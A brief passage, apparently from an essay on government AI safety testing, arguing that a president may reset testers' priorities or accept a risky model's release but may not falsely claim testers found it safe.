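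A president who thinks the testers worry too much about biological weapons could then tell them to spend most of next year on fraud. He could also let a company release a model they consider dangerous and explain to voters why he accepts the risk, but he could not claim that the testers had found the model safe.
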